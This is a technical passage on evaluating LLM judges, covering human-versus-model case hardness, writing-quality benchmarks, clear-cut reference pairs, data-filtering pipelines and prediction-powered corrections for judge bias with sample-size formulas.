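Curators choose clear-cut pairs by how obvious they look to people, but people and LLM judges can find different cases hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 2026) compared people with LLM judges on the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, using the ratings from both human panels. Seventeen open models rated every summary on the same four criteria as the panels. Each pairing of a summary with a criterion counted as one case, for 6,400 in total.

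Cong and colleagues measured how hard each case was, separately for people and for LLMs, as the average distance between its actual ratings and those predicted by a statistical model. The model predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and how strictly raters apply the criterion. It includes the quality of the summary because a bad summary can get low ratings without being hard to rate.

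The two groups' estimates of quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values had one of only 0.09. With only the experts and the seven largest LLMs, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69 while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09, so weak judges and careless crowdworkers don't fully explain the disagreement.

The mismatch varied by criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median. Judging whether a summary was consistent with the article was hard for the LLMs in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the LLMs and 57% for people. The researchers suggest that consistency is demanding for LLMs because it requires checking facts against the source, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence.

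The correlation of 0.09 probably understates the overlap. Each hardness value comes from a small number of ratings, so random error alone would weaken the correlation. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges may struggle with different cases. But about 23% of the cases were easy for people and hard for the LLMs, so a judge may fail on pairs that curators find obvious, which makes those pairs worth testing. For the same reason, we can't use GPT-3.5's undecided verdicts to estimate how many pairs in the corpus people would find close.

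### Scores on closer pairs

The Writing Quality Benchmark tests judges on pairs that are harder to tell apart than a novel and a spam message. Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled it from five collections with 4,729 pairs in total. Both texts in a pair respond to the same writing instruction. Experts supplied the preferences for four of the collections, and crowdworkers supplied them for the fifth, LM Arena.

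The table gives the share of pairs on which each system picked the preferred text. The last column gives results for the small model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits.

| Collection | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: AI and human texts | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice: long AI and human texts | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
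| LAMP: AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic: award-winning authors and student imitations | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena: AI answers | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

A small quality gap can lower a judge's agreement rate to 50%, but it can't explain a rate far below that. GPT-4o chose the AI text in more than 92% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, so it must have detected a difference between the texts. Pangram, which detects AI-generated text and doesn't assess quality, scored 100% on the same pairs. High scores on this collection may therefore come from recognising human authorship rather than from judging the writing.

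Style Mimic avoids this problem because people wrote both texts. GPT-4o was right on 47.7% of the pairs, which is close to guessing, while o3 and the trained model were right on about two thirds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested the open model Gemma3-12B on the LM Arena pairs. It scored 59.6% without further training, the same as o3 scored in 2025. After training on preferences and written human critiques, it reached 65.2%. The remaining errors may partly reflect noise in the crowd's votes, so we don't know how much better a judge could do.

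Specialised training helped less on the matched creative-writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*. Models trained specifically to predict preferences averaged 58.2% there, only 4.3 points above the LLM judges.

More recent judges may still prefer AI writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions by GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. The judge preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and the set-up. The researchers assumed that a good judge should favour the experts. But these models write well enough that the judge may have been right to prefer some of their versions, and only independent readers could determine how many.

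### The case for clear-cut pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about close pairs. Many users want a ranking of texts rather than a verdict on each pair, and errors on clear-cut pairs damage a ranking most.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the right verdict on two texts whose ratings differ by Δ is e^Δ times as likely as the wrong one. At a gap of 0.5, the ratio is only 1.6, so a wrong verdict hardly conflicts with the true ratings. At a gap of 4, the ratio is 55, and a wrong verdict strongly pulls the estimated ratings towards each other. Errors on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while errors on far pairs tend to push a text's rating in one direction.

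For example, suppose two judges each compare all 55 pairs of eleven texts, and we rank the texts by their number of wins. Judge A gets only the ten pairs of neighbours in the true ranking wrong, while Judge B gets only the ten most distant pairs wrong. The table shows each text's wins, with the texts in their true order from best to worst.

| | Wins, from the best text to the worst |
|---|---|
| No errors | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
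| Judge A | 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Judge B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Both judges have an agreement rate of 82%, but judge A recovers the whole ranking except for a tie at each end, while judge B can't separate the best text from the fifth. Judge A's errors mostly cancel out because each text in the middle wrongly loses to the neighbour below it and wrongly beats the one above.

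Brocai and Becker ran a larger simulation in which every judge agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. As more of the disagreements fell on far pairs, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true ranking dropped sharply. The gaps between judges' correlations were smaller when the judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. They also shrank at higher agreement rates, because every judge then came close to the true ranking.

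Brocai and Becker tested six small models on two collections with human ratings. One consists of 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The other consists of 200 student essays on one topic, graded from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose the same text both times.

Six models and two collections give 12 rankings to compare with the human ones. Consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and only 0.25 for the closest quarter, and neither was statistically significant.

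On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of all pairs and 9% of the closest ones, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78% of pairs. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. The pairs on which Gemma was consistent were enough to place most texts roughly where they belonged.

Twelve results from six models are weak evidence for a general rule. The formula for rank correlations used earlier for Gupta and colleagues' judges gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.59 to 0.98 for far pairs and −0.39 to 0.72 for close ones. These intervals are wide even though they treat the 12 results as independent. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could miss moderate effects and that both collections come from education. They also measured whether the models agreed with themselves, which is easier to check than whether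 the models were right.

Their theoretical argument is stronger, and it supports checking a judge on clear-cut pairs. But the far pairs in their experiment are still ordinary pairs, such as a good and a poor student essay on the same topic. Judges differed widely on them, with consistency ranging from 46% to 97%. A reference set of novels and spam may be so easy that every candidate judge scores near 100%, and then it can't show which one would produce the best ranking.

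### Which pairs matter for which use

Whether errors on close pairs matter depends on what researchers do with the ratings. If they only want to remove the worst tenth of a corpus, a judge that misranks two nearly equal texts does little harm, since it may only keep a text just below the threshold in place of one just above it. A judge that rates fluent spam above plain but useful explanations does much more harm, and clear-cut pairs can expose that error.

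To produce a full ranking, the judge has to get far pairs right so that texts end up in the correct region, and many close pairs right to order the texts within a region. Brocai and Becker note that Gemma-3-4B couldn't sort the texts in the middle, even though its overall ranking looked good.

Other uses consist almost entirely of close pairs. Developers may ask a judge to pick the best of several answers from one model, or to compare two versions of a model that perform almost equally well. We can learn very little about how well a judge makes these choices from its agreement on novels and spam. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter for such comparisons and expect them to matter more as judges improve.

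If someone uses a judge to choose one text from each pair, the expected loss per pair is the quality gap multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice, or Δ × σ(−Δ).

| Quality gap | Probability of a wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 |

The loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.3, because errors are rare at much larger gaps and lose little quality at much smaller ones. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model loses the most quality on moderately different texts, such as a competent news article and a slightly clumsy one. A reference set built only from extremes leaves these pairs out.

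Brocai and Becker recommend collecting human rankings rather than isolated pairs, so that the size of each gap is visible. Twenty texts from the target corpus, which form 190 pairs, would be enough for a first look. One person could read the texts in an hour at three minutes each, though ranking them would take longer. Researchers could then report agreement separately for texts ranked next to each other, a few ranks apart and at opposite ends. Each figure would be uncertain with only twenty texts, but researchers could easily spot a judge that guessed on all but the most distant pairs.

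## From agreement on the reference set to ratings of a whole corpus

Wettig and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-3.5's choices, and that model, not GPT-3.5, rated the 254 million passages they wanted to filter. They then used its ratings to pick training text for new language models. The agreement rates of 91.9% to 98.5% apply only to the start of this process, and errors can enter at every later step.

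### From 250,000 pairs to 260 billion tokens

GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts on each criterion. Wettig and colleagues showed it extracts of at most 512 tokens, because it tended to choose by position when the texts were long. Content filters at OpenAI and Microsoft blocked about 4,300 pairs, so some kinds of text may be missing from the results. The comparisons for all four criteria cost $2,820. At that price per pair, the whole check on the reference set would cost about $18.

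The small model has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The researchers trained and tested it only on pairs where GPT-3.5 gave a confident verdict. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93.5% to 95.1% of held-out pairs, depending on the criterion. Agreement was lower for some sources, falling to 88.8% for the educational value of GitHub files.

Finally, the small model rated the corpus in passages of 1,024 tokens. Because the model was trained on short extracts, the researchers split each passage into segments of up to 512 tokens and averaged the segments' ratings. The table shows what evidence they had for each step.

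| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 compares clear-cut texts | Agreement with the curators on the reference set |
| GPT-3.5 compares random extracts from the corpus | Its own consistency, but no human labels |
| The small model imitates GPT-3.5 | Held-out pairs with confident verdicts |
| The small model rates whole passages | The researchers' reading of sample passages |
| New language models learn from the selected text | Scores on ten tasks |

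The reference set covers only the first row. We also can't multiply the agreement rate on that set by the small model's accuracy to get an accuracy for the final ratings, because the two figures come from different pairs. Suppose GPT-3.5 picked the better text in 90% of the confident pairs from the corpus. A small model that matched it on 94.5% of those pairs could be right on anywhere from 84.5% to 95.5% of them. It would reach 95.5% if every disagreement with GPT-3.5 corrected a mistake. The small model can correct random mistakes, because they partly average out during training. But if GPT-3.5 consistently favours pages about schools, the small model will learn this preference as part of the criterion.

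Researchers can check more of the process with almost no extra work by having the small model rate the reference texts too. If it rates a spam message above a novel, at least one of the models is at fault.

### Agreement and benefit for four criteria

To select training text, Wettig and colleagues drew documents at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the rating, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly ratings affect the selection. At a temperature of 2.0, a document rated one standard deviation above the average is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to be drawn as an average one. As the temperature approaches zero, the method takes only the highest-rated documents.

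They also kept each source's share of the corpus fixed, so a preference for Wikipedia over GitHub couldn't change the mix. The ratings only had to rank texts within a source, which the reference set hardly tests because most of its pairs compare different kinds of source. The two tasks differ less than they seem to, though, because 76.5% of the corpus is general web pages. These include many genres, so ranking them also means comparing different kinds of text.

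For each criterion, they selected 30 billion tokens, trained a new language model with 1.3 billion parameters on them, and tested it on ten tasks in reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and world knowledge. A model trained on randomly selected text averaged 44.9 points. The table shows the gains over that model alongside GPT-3.5's agreement rates.

| Criterion | Agreement rate | Gain at temperature 2.0 | Gain from only the highest-rated text |
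|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 97.6% | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Facts and trivia | 91.9% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Educational value | 98.2% | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Required expertise | 98.5% | +1.1 | −1.0 |

GPT-3.5 agreed with the curators about equally often on writing style and educational value. Selecting training text for style barely helped, while selecting for educational value helped about as much as training on 50% more random text. Facts and trivia had the lowest agreement but the second-largest gain. The Spearman correlation between agreement and gain at temperature 2.0 is exactly 0.

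This doesn't show that agreement and benefit are unrelated in general. Four criteria are far too few, and the differences between their agreement rates could be due to chance, as could some of the differences between the gains. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two models on the same randomly selected text, sorted by required expertise in ascending order for one and descending order for the other. Both beat the model that saw the text in random order, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. Perhaps any sorting helps, but half a point may also be normal variation between training runs.

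The value of a criterion also depends on how researchers measure it. Of the four criteria, selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity on held-out text but the worst results on the tasks. *Meta-rater* (2025) later used the same four raters to select text from SlimPajama and tested the resulting models on a different set of tasks. Selecting for writing style raised scores by 2.05 points and selecting for educational value raised them by 2.38, so the gap between the two shrank from 1.7 points to 0.33.

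*DataComp-LM* (2024) more directly compares filters' agreement with human labels and their benefit to trained models. Sixteen AI students and professors labelled about 500 random web documents for quality, and the researchers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well various filters matched the majority label. AskLLM, a filter that asks a language model about each document, reached about 82%. The best and worst of several simple word-based filters both scored about 73%. But models trained on AskLLM's selection averaged about 28.5% on the project's tasks, while models trained on the selections of several word-based filters averaged above 31%.

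A judge's agreement with people on a criterion is therefore evidence that the judge can apply the criterion, but not that the criterion is worth selecting for. GPT-3.5 may recognise polished prose very well even if training on such prose does little to improve a small model's score on science questions. The experiments don't support a stronger conclusion, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to larger models.

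The gains are some indirect evidence that ratings of educational value reflect more than a preference for text like Wikipedia or books. Selecting text for its resemblance to Wikipedia lowered the average by 2.0 points, and selecting for resemblance to books lowered it by 1.1. Ratings that reflected only such a preference would probably have lowered it too.

### False positives at "almost perfect" agreement

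Some researchers rate a corpus to compare groups of texts rather than to train on it, for example to find out whether news articles explain things better than forum posts. They have a judge score both groups, then test whether the average scores differ. To justify using the judge's scores as if people had given them, they report that the judge agrees closely with people on a small sample. Arawjo argues that no level of agreement justifies this, because a judge can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one group.

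Suppose people would score the articles and posts equally on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge scores every article 0.15 points too high and every post 0.15 points too low, and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.89. With 200 texts in each group, the false gap of 0.3 points is about 2.7 standard errors, so a significance test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference between the groups 77% of the time.

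Now suppose the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation drops to 0.45, but the false positive rate also drops, to 27%, because the noise makes the bias harder to detect. Rating more texts makes it easier to detect again, and with 2,000 texts in each group, this judge would produce a false positive 99% of the time. A bias that raised both groups' scores equally would cancel out in the comparison.

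Arawjo simulated many combinations of bias and noise while developing evalstats, a software library for analysing AI evaluations. On a five-point scale, false positives were most common when weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually considered "almost perfect" agreement. The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. With continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the correlation increased. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa meant a lower rate, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

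Rounding probably explains why the risk eventually falls on a five-point scale. If a judge has almost no random error and a bias of less than half a point, its scores round to the grades people gave, and the bias disappears. With slightly more random error, some scores cross the rounding boundary, more often in the direction of the bias.

These simulations show what happens if a judge favours one group, but not how often real judges do. When the simulated judges had no such bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5%. Arawjo also tested real judges' scores on four collections of texts and found average false-positive rates between 57% and 97%, depending on the statistical test. But a different model scored each group in that experiment, which nearly guarantees a difference in bias.

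A demonstration with student essays is closer to normal practice. Trained raters had scored 860 essays written by English learners on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo had six language models score the essays and averaged the results. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average had a kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But across all 860 essays, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average and those about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

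A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In an example with synthetic data, a new prompt improved an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it. The judge favoured long answers, so its scores showed no difference between the old and new versions, although its agreement with people was 0.83.

### Correcting the average with a random sample

Researchers can correct for the judge's bias without knowing its cause. They have people score a random sample of the texts, measure how far the judge is off on average, and adjust the result for the whole corpus by that amount. This method, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. If f is the judge's score and y the human one, the estimate of the average human score is

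θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first sum covers all N texts, and the second covers the n texts that people labelled. If those n texts are a random sample, the average difference between their human and judge scores is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across the corpus. Adding this sample difference to the judge's corpus average therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average human score, however biased the judge is.

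For example, suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 texts. On a random sample of 100, it passes 72 and people pass 60. The judge is 12 points too lenient on the sample, so the estimate is

70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%.

The estimate is slightly below the 60% that people passed because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the corpus. This suggests that the texts in the sample happened to be slightly better than those in the corpus overall.

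The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for pass-or-fail verdicts, which has one part for each of the two sums. Suppose the judge passed 14 texts in the sample that people failed, and failed 2 that people passed. The differences then have a variance of 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and the standard error is

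SE = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000 + 0.1456 / 100) = 0.038.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 10,000 texts | 70% | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| Human verdicts on 100 texts | 60% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| Both, with the correction | 58% | 50.5% to 65.5% |

The judge's verdicts alone give a very narrow interval that probably doesn't contain the true figure, even though the judge has a "substantial" kappa of 0.65. The corrected interval is about a fifth narrower than the one from human labels alone.

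If the judge is poor, the correction can make the estimate less certain than the human labels alone would. A refined version of the method therefore gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

θ̂ = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample).

In the example, a weight of 0 gives 60%, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier 58%. The variance is smallest at a weight of about 0.73, which gives 58.5%. This weight is uncertain when there are few labels, so Arawjo adjusts it based on how consistently the judge seems informative when the labels are resampled, and widens the interval accordingly.

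For the student essays, the corrected test used the 30 human scores per topic and found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to label, and the corrected test found a difference in only 5% of them, the expected rate when there is no real difference. In the feedback example, 15 human scores for each version were enough to put the new version ahead by 1.43 points. This was partly luck, since the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of repeated simulations.

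The correction applies to averages and comparisons, not to individual texts, so in the pass-or-fail example the judge would still keep the same 7,000 texts for training. In the labelled sample, people failed 14 of the 72 texts that the judge passed, so they would probably fail about 19% of those 7,000.

### Why clear-cut texts can't supply the correction

Suppose the researchers calculate the correction from a reference set of 40 strong and 40 weak texts instead. The judge passes all the strong texts and fails all the weak ones, and so do people. The average difference is zero, and the estimate for the corpus is

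70% + (50% − 50%) = 70%.

The true figure may be near 58%, but the correction misses this because the judge makes its mistakes on ordinary texts, and the reference set contains no ordinary texts. The standard error is also misleading. The judge and the people never disagree on the reference set, so the second part of the variance is zero and the interval is still 69.1% to 70.9%. The researchers can therefore report that they corrected for the judge's bias even though the correction didn't change the result.

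If the judge wrongly passes one spam message, the correction is −1/80, or −1.25 points. The estimate becomes 68.75%, still far too high.

Perfect agreement also makes the interval too narrow in a small random sample. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary texts to each group, one on which the judge is too lenient and one on which it is too strict. This leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval. With the 80 clear-cut texts, it would widen to about 66.5% to 73.5%, which still excludes 58%. The adjustment allows for chance in a random sample but can't correct for choosing unusually easy texts.

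Arawjo also simulated people choosing texts to label non-randomly from the data under study. The corrected tests still produced false positives only 5% to 6% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for uncorrected tests, but their rate was much higher in some scenarios and reached 59% for one test. Correcting with a non-random sample can therefore be better than not correcting, but it doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. A curated reference set is further from a random sample than these simulated ones, since many of its texts don't come from the target corpus.

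### How many texts people need to label

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the problem as a two-stage sampling design. The judge first rates every text, and people then rate a subsample, with each text's probability of selection set in advance. The estimate starts from the judge's ratings and adds a correction for each text in the subsample, which is the human rating minus the judge's, divided by the text's probability of selection. If every text has the same probability, this is the basic formula for prediction-powered inference.

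Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because it is valid if either the predictions or the assumed selection probabilities are right. Here the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so the estimate is valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, and the only consequence is that people have to label more texts.

To plan a study, researchers decide how many human ratings, n*, they would want if they had no judge. They also need ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. If the judge rates N texts, the number that people have to rate is

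n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N).

In one of the examples by Kim, the target is the precision of 200 human ratings and ρ² is 0.7. People have to rate 65 texts if the judge rates 2,000, and 93 if it rates only 400. As the judge rates more texts, the number of human ratings needed falls toward n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, but never below it. For a corpus of 254 million passages, corpus size has practically no effect on that number.

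A weak judge saves human raters little work. For a target of 100 and a ρ² of 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With a ρ² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces that number from 33 to 25.

Arawjo's rules of thumb rest on the same relationship. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, each human label counts as about one and a half labels. If ρ² is below 0.2, or kappa is below about 0.4, the judge adds almost nothing to the human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly sampled human labels per group, treats 15 as the minimum, and says researchers should apply the correction however high the agreement is.

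A judge can still save only a modest amount of human labeling. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per group, and a ρ² of 0.4, the estimate is about as precise as one from 47 human labels. If people could score another 17 texts per group in less time than it takes to set up and check a judge, they may as well score the texts themselves.

Researchers have to estimate ρ² before they begin, and an optimistic estimate leaves them with too few labels. Suppose they plan for a ρ² of 0.7 and collect 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.4. They will get the precision of about 106 ratings instead of 200. A reference set of clear-cut texts is especially unsuitable for estimating ρ², because a wide range of quality inflates the correlation. If the correlation on novels and spam is 0.97, ρ² is 0.94, and the formula gives a sample size of only about 12 human ratings for a large corpus. At a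 true ρ² of 0.4, those 12 would give the precision of about 20. Kim recommends using a deliberately low estimate or repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values.

People can also label more texts of the kinds on which the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with 500 texts of each of two kinds, for which ρ² is 0.8 and 0.3. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 94 texts, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The saving is at most 12.9% in the cases Kim tried, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability is similar for both kinds. A poor allocation can add far more ratings than a good one saves, since 150 and 45 ratings would give the same precision as 33 and 61. Sampling both kinds at the same rate is safer unless the researchers have good evidence about where the judge is weak.

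Both methods treat the human ratings as correct, so they can't remove a bias that the raters share.

### Using a curated set and a random sample together

A curated set is most useful before the large run. Researchers can use it to reject a judge that rates spam above novels, to compare prompts, and to test for suspected shortcuts, for example with school prospectuses. If they tune the prompt on the random sample, the correction will be too small.

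Once researchers have settled on a judge and a prompt, they can draw a random sample from the target corpus and have people label it. Comparing these labels with the judge's ratings shows how large the judge's errors are on the texts it will rate. To compare groups of texts, they need a separate sample from each group.

A random sample can miss rare kinds of text. If school prospectuses make up 1% of the corpus, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. The curated set can include ten prospectuses. If the judge fails on those ten, the researchers can revise the prompt and then draw a new random sample to measure the revised judge.
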